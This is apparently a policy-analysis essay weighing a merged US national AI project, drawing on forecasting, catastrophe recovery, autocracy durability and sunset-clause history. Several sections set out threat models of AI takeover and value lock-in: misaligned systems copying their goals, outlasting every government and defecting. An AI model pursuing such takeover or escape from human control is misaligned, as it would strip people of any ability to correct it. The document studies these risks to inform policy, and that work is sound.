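Short-term forecasts are a good test of who understands the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median date for AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' date and five before the experts'. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that progress has been faster than even people who expected it to be fast had predicted. These errors are a reason to give less weight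 to forecasts of low risk that depended on slow progress. But the institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their short-term records don't show which group's estimate of extinction risk to trust.

The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo will also resolve soon. If such an explosion happens before 2029, the odds should shift toward Kokotajlo's model of AI progress by a factor of at least 2.5. If it doesn't, they should shift toward Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6. Either result would provide a lot of evidence about when superintelligence might arrive, but the arrival date is one of the two inputs that hardly affect the choice about the project. Short-term forecasts so far provide much less evidence about whether alignment will be solved or whether a president would abuse a merged project.

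Waiting to see whether a takeover happens is even less informative. Even if Christiano's estimate for next year is exactly right, there will most likely be no takeover that year. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of AI takeover each year and another gives 1%. A year without a takeover is only 1.1 times as likely if the second forecaster is right as if the first is. Someone who started out thinking each was equally likely to be right would, after ten years without a takeover, put only about a 72% chance on the second.

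### Which estimates are most worth improving

Better information is worth getting only if it could change the decision. Suppose s is 0.5 and the chance of solving alignment is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. At 20%, the project lowers expected loss by 6.7 points, where one point is 1% of what an AI takeover would destroy. At 80%, it raises expected loss by 3.5 points. The average is a reduction of 1.6 points, so a government that has to decide now should go ahead. A government that could first learn which chance was correct would go ahead only if it was 20%, for an average reduction of 3.3 points. Learning this first therefore lowers expected loss by a further 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points from going ahead without it.

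The same calculation works for the other inputs, using the low and high values from the table above. Knowing what share of AI takeovers the project would prevent is also worth 1.7 points, and knowing how often unsolved alignment leads to takeover is worth 1.2. Learning whether s is 0.1 or 0.9 would be worth 0.6. Knowing the chance of human takeover once alignment is solved is worth 0.5, and knowing the project's effect on that chance is worth 0.3. Better estimates of misuse or of the arrival of superintelligence are worth nothing for this choice, because no value in the range would change it. The ranking depends on the ranges, which are rough, and on what one already believes. Someone who gives alignment an 80% chance of being solved has reason to study coups, because the low value for either the chance of human takeover or the project's effect on it would make the project worth having. For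 someone who gives alignment only a 20% chance, even the high values for both would not change the choice.

Published surveys often cover the size of AI risk and the date of advanced AI, but hardly anyone has asked how much a merger would change the chance of AI takeover or human takeover. A forecasting group could ask the same people for the chances of AI takeover, human takeover, a misuse catastrophe and none of these by 2050, with the answers summing to 100%. It could then repeat the question for a world with a single American project and a world without one, and use the difference between the two sets of answers in the formula.

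Such questions need careful wording. A government would be most likely to merge its AI companies when the danger already looked severe, so forecasters might think an AI takeover is more likely if a merger happens, even if mergers reduce the risk. Asking them to imagine that the government decided by lottery whether to merge the companies would remove this problem, at least for people who take the instruction seriously. Forecasters who work at the AI companies may also have an interest in the answer, which is a reason to report their estimates separately.

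Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without forecasting. Security is one example, and it matters because a merged project gains more from slowing down if rivals can't steal its work. According to Constantin, Christiano says that extremely unsophisticated actors recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Outside testers could measure how much harder the systems become to breach over that time. nonplus also ends with the questions whose answers would most change the estimates for power concentration, and researchers could start with those.

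Only some of this research is worth waiting for, because delaying the project carries its own risk. If the risk of AI takeover is 10% over the next year and the project would cut it by a fifth, a year's delay gives up as much as two percentage points of risk reduction, which is more than any single answer above is worth. Six months' delay gives up about one point, so on these numbers only a short, well-aimed study would justify waiting. In the meantime, companies and officials could prepare the project's safeguards, since most of these would be useful even if the companies stayed separate.

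## Historical evidence on recovery from catastrophe and escape from autocracy

Some strategists try to avoid the dispute over probabilities by giving priority to irreversible harms. They argue that survivors of a disaster can rebuild, however many people have died, but people under a ruler that nobody can ever remove cannot recover. By this argument, a misuse catastrophe with survivors ranks below both AI takeover and permanent autocracy. The ranking depends on how often civilizations recover from catastrophe and how often people escape from autocracy, and there is historical evidence on both.

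The argument grew out of a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarizes his view that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people alive, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the point to anything that permanently and drastically limits what humanity could become, including a dictatorship that never ends. He also proposed maxipok, the rule of maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without such a catastrophe. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He stresses that humanity can't learn to prevent such catastrophes by trial and error, because it could not recover from the first one.

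Beard and Torres (2024), in a critical history of research on existential risk, describe an early phase built on a techno-utopian worldview and a later phase that grew out of longtermism, in which researchers aim to create as much value as possible. On either view, the argument for ranking a dictatorship above a plague depends on how much good the distant future could contain, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has much less reason to accept it.

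For people who do accept the premise, recoverability can go directly into the severity of an outcome:

severity = 1 − (chance of recovery × share of the original prospects regained)

An outcome has a severity of 1 if it permanently destroys everything of value. If people were certain to recover fully, the severity would be close to zero, however many had died.

### Recovery from mass death and collapse

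The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and the population didn't recover until about the 16th century. But governments, farms and universities kept working. Luisa Rodriguez, who has written two studies of civilizational collapse, cites estimates that the survivors had up to twice the resources they had before. Some historians think the high wages that followed helped cause the industrial revolution, because expensive labor gave people a reason to invent machines.

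The World Wars killed a smaller share of humanity, about 3% in the second, but destroyed far more buildings and factories. West Germany and Japan were richer than before the war within about fifteen years of its end, and by the late 1950s Hiroshima had more residents than before the bomb.

Some societies lost much more. Roman's *Theories and Models* quotes Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The western Roman Empire is the standard example. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery, and its iron production rose sharply. The Song dynasty survived in the south after 1127, but growth stalled when it fell in the 13th century, and Britain industrialized about five centuries later. A collapse can therefore delay development by centuries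 even when it doesn't destroy everything.

In all these cases, part of the world escaped the disaster. Scholars in Constantinople and the Islamic world kept ancient learning that western Europe had lost, and American aid helped Germany and Japan rebuild. No historical case combines the death rate of the Black Death with the destruction of the World Wars everywhere at once, so estimates of recovery from a global collapse have to extrapolate from smaller disasters.

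The more careful of Rodriguez's two studies is *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). In it, Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely the survivors would be to die out within about a generation:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
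| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She doesn't expect extinction to become more likely than not until the population falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Leftover food and supplies would give survivors one to ten years to learn to farm and fish. A group of 100 to 1,000 people could be enough to repopulate the Earth. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

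Having more survivors also helps because they would live in scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If there are 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be that likely to die out. The calculation treats the groups as independent, which she acknowledges is a strong assumption. If there is a 5% chance that one cause kills them all, extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are.

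Rodriguez's other study is about whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society, which survival alone doesn't guarantee. It draws heavily on work by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch, and by Haydn Belfield, who contributed a chapter on recovery to *How Worlds Collapse*. Rodriguez drafted the study in 2019 and 2020 and released the draft two years later, with a warning that parts of it are probably substantially wrong.

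Humans took 200,000 to 300,000 years to reach industrial society the first time. With leftover tools, books and skills, Rodriguez guesses that survivors could do it again in 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. She then assumes that only natural disasters could end humanity in the meantime, with a one in 870,000 chance each year. The risk of extinction is then about 4% over 33,000 years and almost zero over 100 years. This is roughly how she gets a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery.

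### Doubts about recovery

These odds only account for survivors dying out before recovery. Survivors might also live on indefinitely without industrializing. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would probably invent it again, but the industrial revolution happened only once. Rodriguez's best guess is that farmers starting from scratch would take about 10,000 years to industrialize, though it could take 90,000 if Britain got lucky. At her rate of natural extinction, the chance that industry returns before humanity dies out is about 99% if it takes 10,000 years and 91% if it takes 90,000. So even if Britain was lucky, that is a weaker reason to doubt recovery than it seems, as long as nothing makes industry impossible.

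Resource shortages could make recovery much harder, because earlier generations have already used the coal, oil and ore that were easiest to reach. Rodriguez expects this to slow recovery, but expects leftover vehicles, engines and generators to speed it up, and notes that phosphorus for fertilizer would last for centuries. She has become more worried about climate. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. At the rate of natural extinction she uses, a 200,000-year delay carries about a 21% risk of extinction.

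Knowledge can disappear within a lifetime. More than 100 well-equipped members of the Franklin expedition died stranded in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them could feed themselves without modern systems. But these farmers don't know how to run a power plant, and the people who do would be dead within decades. After that, books would help only if someone could still understand them and had a reason to try.

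The historical evidence applies least to engineered pathogens. The Black Death was a natural disease, and natural diseases spare many people, partly because killing hosts too fast limits their spread. An attacker could choose a pathogen for both spread and deadliness, or release several at once. Survivors might also avoid each other for fear of infection and stay in groups too small to last, which is one of Rodriguez's main uncertainties about the case with 800,000 survivors. Her calculation is less reassuring if the groups face the same disease than if they face separate dangers, such as local droughts.

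A rebuilt society might also have worse values. MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, recommends a talk in which the philosopher Karim Jebari asks how closely a recovered civilization would resemble one that had never collapsed. Democracy and the abolition of slavery may have depended on events that wouldn't happen again. A rebuilt society could also turn out better, and nobody has a good way to estimate how it would compare on average.

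This doubt matters more to the severity of a collapse than the others. If people have a 97% chance of recovering and would regain 90% of their original prospects, the severity is 0.13. If they would regain only half, it is 0.52. Lowering the chance of recovery to 90% while keeping the regained prospects at 90% raises the severity only to 0.19.

Most misuse catastrophes wouldn't cause a collapse. If one in five did, with a severity of 0.13, and the others did no lasting damage, the average severity would be about 0.025, a quarter of the 0.1 used in the worked examples for the single national project. For someone who thinks a rebuilt society would be half as good, the average would be about 0.1.

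### How long autocracies last and how they end

The best data on autocracy cover far more cases than the data on collapse. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can influence them, so a regime can outlast its leader. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, for example, Hosni Mubarak succeeded him from the same inner circle and the Egyptian regime continued.

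The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. Escaping autocracy altogether took longer, because more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. Iran, for example, went from monarchy to theocracy in 1979 with no democratic period in between. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on how researchers measure democracy. Fewer than a quarter of all changes of leader led to democracy.

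Democracy followed nearly three quarters of the time when insiders changed the rules or the regime lost an election, but less than one time in five after coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions. Geddes and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that force prevents democracy, since the same conditions may both make an exit violent and make democracy unlikely. More than 80% of personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, ended by force. An AI-enabled dictatorship would probably be closest to this type.

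These figures might suggest that no autocracy is permanent, but they can't show that directly, because a regime that never ended would just appear in the data as one that hadn't ended by 2010. They do show how much AI would have to change. Suppose half of all autocracies end every 25 years, which is roughly the postwar record, and that the rate never varies. The table shows what happens if AI makes escape 10, 100 or 1,000 times rarer:

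| Time in which half of autocracies end | Still there after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 6% | Almost none | Almost none |
| 250 years | 76% | 6% | Almost none |
| 2,500 years | 97% | 76% | 6% |
| 25,000 years | 99.7% | 97% | 76% |

Real rates vary, and regimes that have already survived a long time may be the most durable. But the table shows that a regime can be very durable by historical standards and still be far from permanent. An autocracy would be permanent only if nearly every way out of it were closed. If four kinds of exit each accounted for a quarter of the escapes and AI closed three of them completely, half of the surviving autocracies would still end every 100 years, and only about one in 1,000 would last 1,000 years.

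### Which exits AI could close

The main totalitarian states of the 20th century didn't last long. In his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" (extracts in Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao died, and that Hitler's regime lost a war within thirteen years. Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or whether the world was lucky.

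He thinks the answer depends mostly on succession, because a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. The postwar data fit this to some extent. Monarchies, which have settled rules for succession, failed at about 2% a year, and military regimes at about 13%. The two differ in many other ways, so succession may explain only part of the gap. AI could keep succession from ending a regime if medicine kept a ruler alive or if AI systems went on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. But the ruler would have to hand real power to a machine, and would want to be very sure of it first.

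Defection by insiders has ended many regimes. When protests drove Zine Ben Ali out of Tunisia in 2011, officers and officials who had supported him helped move the country toward democracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar says that a ruler's need for other people's cooperation limits how abhorrent the ruler's plans can be, and she expects loyal AI workforces to remove that limit. Caplan had earlier looked for ways a regime might screen people for loyalty. Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* quotes him suggesting genetic testing, since political orientation is partly heritable. AI that reads every official's messages would test loyalty much more directly.

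Automation shifts the danger of defection from generals to the people who train and maintain the AI. These people are fewer and easier to watch, but their betrayal could be decisive. Misaligned systems could also defect, which would end the autocracy without freeing its subjects.

Revolt is probably the easiest way out of autocracy to block, because automation would replace the workers who might strike and the soldiers who might refuse to shoot. But revolt was never a reliable route to democracy. Even in the postwar period, forced exits led to democracy less than a fifth of the time, so losing this route would reduce the chance of a good outcome less than it would reduce the chance of any change at all.

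Negotiated exits have a much better record, and AI's effect on them is harder to guess. Rulers negotiate when the alternative looks worse, and a ruler with obedient machines faces little pressure to do so. But rulers also stay in office because they fear what will happen to them afterwards. In the postwar data, 69% of personalist leaders went into exile, went to prison or died after losing power, compared with 37% of leaders from dominant parties. If AI could guarantee a former dictator's safety, stepping down would be less frightening. Negotiation is therefore the one exit that AI might make easier, though only for rulers who want to leave.

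Foreign pressure can also end an autocracy, even without a war. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state with free neighbors must either fall behind them or let its future leaders learn from the outside world, where what they see weakens their commitment. A world government would have no neighbors to keep up with, so Caplan considers movement toward one the greatest political danger. Foreign powers can also prop up dictators. The number of dominant-party regimes fell by about half at the end of the Cold War, which Geddes and colleagues link to the superpowers' earlier support for friendly autocracies.

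AI removes this way out only if one country or group gets so far ahead that nobody else can threaten it. A human takeover of one country is therefore much easier to recover from than a takeover of the world. A wide American lead would give the single national project time for safety work, but it would also leave no foreign power able to resist anyone who seized the project.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could block all the ways of escaping autocracy at once. Karnofsky had earlier written in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was a weak point of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He called his discussion hand-wavy and could cite only some informal notes by Riedel. *What is lock-in* reports Riedel's strict definition, under which an AI-based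 order locks in its values if it has a single decision-making body at the top and that body's values never change. By that standard, a dictatorship in one country isn't locked in while it has serious rivals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could counter the reasons institutions change. People die and their successors disagree with them, but a computer can store a detailed record of someone's values, keep many copies and correct any errors. Officials drift away from their instructions, but AI systems can check each other against the original record. Natural disasters and attacks destroy institutions, but one with most of the world's economic and military power could spread its copies widely and defend itself. If the leading powers set up such an institution, they argue, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions, though they don't claim that this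 is likely.

The argument answers the objection that closing three of the four routes out of autocracy isn't enough, because the same technology would replace the ruler's heirs, officials, soldiers and workers. But developers would still have to solve alignment well enough that the AI keeps its goals while it redesigns itself. The ruler would also have to settle on values precise enough to guide decisions in situations nobody has imagined, and want to prevent any later change of mind. Large organizations and old software tend to become harder to adapt as they age, and nobody knows whether an AI government would too. These problems make lock-in less likely in the first decades, but if the AI solved them early, the regime would no longer grow more vulnerable with age.

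In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reaches a figure below 1% using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. *Stable totalitarianism* suggests the figure might be low because a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change, and no totalitarian state has come close. nonplus's estimate of a 23% chance of control by fewer than 25 people is far higher, but it assumes aligned superintelligence and doesn't require the rulers to be totalitarian.

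MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that outcomes could become permanent without a dictator. They think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as who owns resources in space and what rights digital beings have. They reject the view that everything depends on alignment and that aligned AI would then solve every other problem. If they are right, giving priority to irreversible harms doesn't mean giving priority to misalignment alone, because a well-meaning government with aligned AI could also make permanent mistakes.

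### AI takeover has no precedent

There are no data on how long an AI takeover would last, so estimates have to rest on which of the ways autocracies have ended would still be possible. AI systems don't grow old, and they can pass their goals to copies of themselves instead of to an heir who thinks differently. They wouldn't need human workers or soldiers, and a revolt would have to defeat systems that had already beaten every government.

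People might still have ways to escape rule by AI. An AI that kept training could change its goals, and copies that learned different things could end up in conflict. If several AI systems shared power, one of them might find human allies useful. Any of these could shorten a particular system's rule, but another AI regime might replace it, just as new autocracies replaced most of the postwar autocracies that fell. People would regain control only if they were still alive and the winner let them.

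Recovery from AI takeover seems less likely than recovery from human takeover, if only because some humans remain near the center of power under a dictator and their interests overlap more with everyone else's. But this argument is about incentives, and the evidence from the 280 regimes doesn't directly support it. An AI with fairly good values might also be more willing than a frightened dictator to give power back.

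### Testing the priority for irreversible harms

Irreversibility comes in degrees, which affects the case for the single project. In the original invented example, the project is worth having if human takeover is less than 0.7 times as bad as AI takeover. Both kinds of takeover are lasting by definition, so this version of the example instead counts every AI-enabled seizure of power, including those that might not last. Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be exactly as bad as a permanent AI takeover, and that people who escape a dictatorship regain everything. The project then lowers expected loss only if more than 30% of the dictatorships would end in escape. If people also had a 10% chance of recovering from AI rule, the threshold would rise to about 37%.

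Based on postwar history, the chance of escape would be well above 30%, while someone persuaded by *AGI and Lock-in* might put it close to zero. Calling both outcomes "irreversible" hides this disagreement. Giving irreversible harms extra priority would also count permanence twice, since their severity already includes it.

Recoverable disasters can also lead to lasting ones, most obviously when a government uses an attack to justify emergency rule. An engineered pandemic might also cause a collapse from which people never recover. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. By those estimates, halving the risk from pandemics does more good than cutting the risk from AI by a tenth. Someone who ranks every misuse catastrophe as less serious would miss this.

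Acting on the fear of one permanent disaster can cause another. Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of catastrophe will be used to justify a world government, which will turn out to be the greater threat. He concludes that moderation and inaction are underrated, but this is less convincing for AI, because leaving several companies to race also has permanent consequences.

A rule that gives strict priority to avoiding permanent loss fails most clearly when the chance of that loss is tiny. Suppose a health program would certainly prevent a pandemic that kills 100 million people, but its surveillance system adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a permanent dictatorship that destroys all the value of the future. The strict rule rejects the program. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Even if we count the dictatorship as the loss of all 10¹⁶, the expected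 loss is 10 million lives, a tenth of what the program saves. Nearly every large policy has some such effect on the distant future, so under a strict rule, certain deaths would almost never influence a decision.

Multiplying by the probability doesn't fully solve the problem. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people, the expected loss would be 10 billion lives and the program would look harmful again. The one-in-a-billion figure, like estimates for other remote possibilities, deserves a heavy discount if no evidence supports it. Bostrom himself presents maxipok as a rule of thumb.

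Even a reasonable version of the priority gives little help in choosing between rule by AI and rule by a few people, since it puts both in the same class. It matters more for restricting access to the strongest models, which trades a recoverable harm against a possibly permanent one. In an earlier example, where misuse had a severity of 0.1, such a restriction was worthwhile only if human takeover was less than 0.26 times as bad as AI takeover. Fairly optimistic views about recovery lower the severity to 0.025 and the limit to about 0.07, so hardly anyone who cares about the long-term future should accept the restriction.

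People who care only about those alive today would reach the opposite conclusion from the same history. Suppose a misuse catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity and, as before, an AI takeover kills half and a dictator kills 5%. For people with this view, misuse then has a severity of 0.2 relative to AI takeover, and human takeover 0.1. The limit is about 0.52, so they should support the restrictions. Evidence that later generations would recover gives them no reason to change their minds.

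## Historical evidence on temporary powers and reversible safeguards

A government that can't tell which danger is greater can try to choose a measure it can reverse. For example, it could set up a single national project for five years, then decide again when it knows more. Reversibility matters because some outcomes, such as a lasting takeover, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake. But a temporary project is safer only if it ends, and temporary powers often continue past their planned end.

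### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) explains why keeping a choice open has value, using the example of developing wild land. Building on the land can't be undone, so if people will know more next year about what the wild land is worth, waiting lets them use that knowledge to decide whether to build. Keeping that choice has value even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD calls this quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) makes a similar argument.

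Comparing averages misses the value of waiting because it assumes the government must decide today. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a permanent single project is worth +10 if racing between companies is the main danger and −8 if abuse of power is, and that the two are equally likely. The average is +1, so the project looks better than nothing. But if the government could learn next year which danger was the main one, and build the project only if that danger was racing, the average would be +5. Waiting would then be worth four points more than building at once, minus any losses from the delay.

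The argument holds only if the government can get the information while it waits. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed this, since in their model people learn about the consequences of development whether or not anyone develops the land. The government could learn how fast China is catching up while it waits, for example, but it would have to run the single project to learn whether the supervising council ever refuses the president anything. When people learn by doing, a trial is worth more than a delay. Later economists also found that Arrow and Fisher's result holds for all-or-nothing choices but can fail when the choice is how much to build.

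### A temporary project in numbers

A trial can be added to the same example:

| | Racing is the main danger | Abuse of power is the main danger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent project | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| Temporary project that ends if it should | +9 | −3 | +3 |
| Temporary project that never ends | +9 | −9 | 0 |

The temporary version is one point worse to run, because the government has to stay ready to end the project. The legislature renews the project if racing turns out to be the main danger. If abuse of power is the main danger and the project ends on time, it does only three points of damage.

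Let f be the chance that the project fails to end when it should. The temporary version averages 3 − 3f, which exceeds the permanent version's +1 only if f is below two thirds. At f = 50% it averages 1.5, and at f = 80% it averages 0.6. Under minimax regret, which ignores probabilities, the temporary version is the better choice at any f, because it never scores more than one point below the permanent one.

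A legislature's renewal rate differs from f because some powers deserve renewal. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti-terrorism laws* (2016) makes this point about British powers to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects. Parliament was about to extend them, but they may have been worth keeping, since ministers had used them against six new people in three months. Suppose legislatures renew every temporary power that ought to continue. An f of two thirds then corresponds to a renewal rate of 83% if half of all temporary powers ought to end, and 89% if only a third ought to end. A temporary project can therefore be the better choice even if legislatures renew most temporary powers.

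### How often temporary powers end

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of the act's sections to expire at the end of 2005. Yeh and Doyle (2006), in *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*, report that Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The other two covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, lists eight extensions before both expired in March 2020, more than 14 years after the original date. They still applied to investigations that had already begun.

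One of those deadlines did change policy. In 2013 the press revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the business records section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Renewal became so controversial that the powers lapsed for a day in June 2015, and Congress restored them with new limits. The expiry date gave reformers leverage, but the information they needed came from a leak, not from the scheduled reviews. Without a leak, a secret AI project could continue through several renewals.

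Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in July 2008 to replace a 180-day law that had expired that February. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal set a new expiry date, and legislators made most of their changes to the law when they renewed it. The 2024 renewal tightened oversight of FBI searches but also widened the range of companies that must help with the collection.

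In 2026 Congress extended Section 702 by ten days in April, then by six weeks, and the law lapsed on June 12. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that lawmakers seemed to be moving toward a three-year extension until President Trump picked Bill Pulte, known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice because they feared how he would use the power. That is a reasonable concern for a deadline to bring out, but Congress never decided that the program itself should end.

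The surveillance also continued after the law lapsed. A court had approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that such orders stay in force after the law that authorized them ends. Collection can therefore run until March 17, 2027. This may be why Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no hurry a month after the lapse. Two senior Republican senators had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes a push in November to restore the law before newly elected members arrive. On December 4, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still listed restoration as an open question.

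Congress passed a ten-year federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 and let it expire on schedule in September 2004. But the ban restricted gun makers and owners, who were well organized and wanted it gone, and no agency depended on it. By contrast, the agencies that use surveillance powers argue for renewing them, while most of the people affected never find out. The single project would be more like surveillance, since it would have thousands of employees, powerful patrons and a great deal of secrecy.

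States of emergency have a poor record of staying temporary, too. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. France declared an emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times and ended it in November 2017, but only after writing several of its powers into ordinary law.

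Reviews can also become a formality. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister who had proposed the renewal, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2006, thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the law that replaced that power. The detention power ended because Britain's highest court ruled against it in December 2004. In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) expected an expiry date and a formal review to make little difference to the Australian intelligence agency's powers to question and detain people.

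There is little systematic evidence. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, noted a lack of empirical research on temporary laws. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes a study of whether expiry rules for agencies and regulations made government leaner in American states from 1963 to 2022, so it provides little evidence about security powers.

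The 16 PATRIOT Act sections allow a crude estimate of f. Congress made 14 of them (88%) permanent at the first review. If half of the 16 deserved to end, f was 75%, and the temporary project in the example would be worse than the permanent one. If a third deserved to end, f was about 63%, and the temporary project would be slightly better. One vote on one law is weak evidence, and somebody who thinks all 14 sections were useful would put f much lower. Together with the other cases, it suggests a range of roughly 50% to 80% for a power that a security agency wants to keep. The break-even value lies inside that range, so an expiry date alone is not enough to make the temporary project the better choice.

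The estimate also doesn't account for powers that end late. American democracy survived the delay before the PATRIOT Act's business records power ended, but a few extra years of control over the most powerful AI could be enough for its holders to make themselves impossible to remove.

### Safeguards that someone can undo

An expiry date is one of several ways to keep a decision reversible. Each works only under certain conditions.

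Staged release means giving a new model to a few testers first, then to paying customers through the developer's own servers, and later to everyone. As long as the model stays on those servers, the developer can withdraw it or add restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019 and finished by publishing the full model's weights, after which it could no longer withdraw or restrict the model. If the weights are stolen, the developer also loses control, so staged release depends on good security. A company will also be reluctant to withdraw a model that its customers have built products on.

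The value of waiting applies to publishing a model's weights, because a developer can publish them later but can't undo publication. That is a reason to wait when testers are about to learn, for example, whether the model helps novices make a pathogen. It isn't a reason to wait forever, since closed weights also concentrate power.

An expiring license lets a company train or run a powerful system for a fixed period, then requires it to apply again. This puts the burden on the company, since the permission ends if the regulator does nothing. The safeguard fails if renewal becomes automatic, as nearly happened with Britain's terrorism powers, or if permissions outlast the law they were granted under, as with Section 702. A law for the single project could make every contract and authorization issued under it end on the same day as the project.

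Dividing authority among several bodies makes it harder to extend a project improperly. If a single body decides on renewal and refuses 30% of the time when the project should end, f is 70%, which is slightly too high. If three such bodies must all agree, and each judges independently, f falls to 34%. But more vetoes also mean more mistakes. If each body wrongly refuses 10% of the time when the project is working, the three together would wrongly end it 27% of the time. If a wrongful ending cuts the project's value from 9 to 2, the temporary version averages about 1.0 with three bodies, compared with 0.55 with one. This is a large improvement, but it only brings the temporary project level with the permanent one. Dividing authority helps much less if the three bodies aren't independent, like the council in the Project Fortress story.

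The last type of safeguard concerns what remains after a project ends. Before merging, each company could place its models, code and training records in escrow with an independent holder, who would return them only under agreed conditions. The companies could then compete again if the project ended. But AI advances quickly, so a company that got back a two-year-old model would be far behind anyone who kept the project's latest one. The escrow would therefore need regular updates that include the project's own advances.

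A law could instead require the project to delete personal data it had gathered, or models it had built for surveillance. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting years of phone records because it had received some that it had no authority to hold, and the public had to trust that it had done so. It is hard to prove that no copy is left. Deletion is also irreversible and could destroy evidence that auditors need to find out whether someone misused the project. It would be sensible to seal the material, let auditors examine it, and then delete it.

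### Expiry and review clauses in AI law

Some AI laws and proposals from 2025 have sunset clauses. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024, was due to expire in May 2025, but that year the legislature extended it to July 2027. The extension fits the general pattern of renewal, though it is weak evidence about more far-reaching laws because the act is a modest consumer law.

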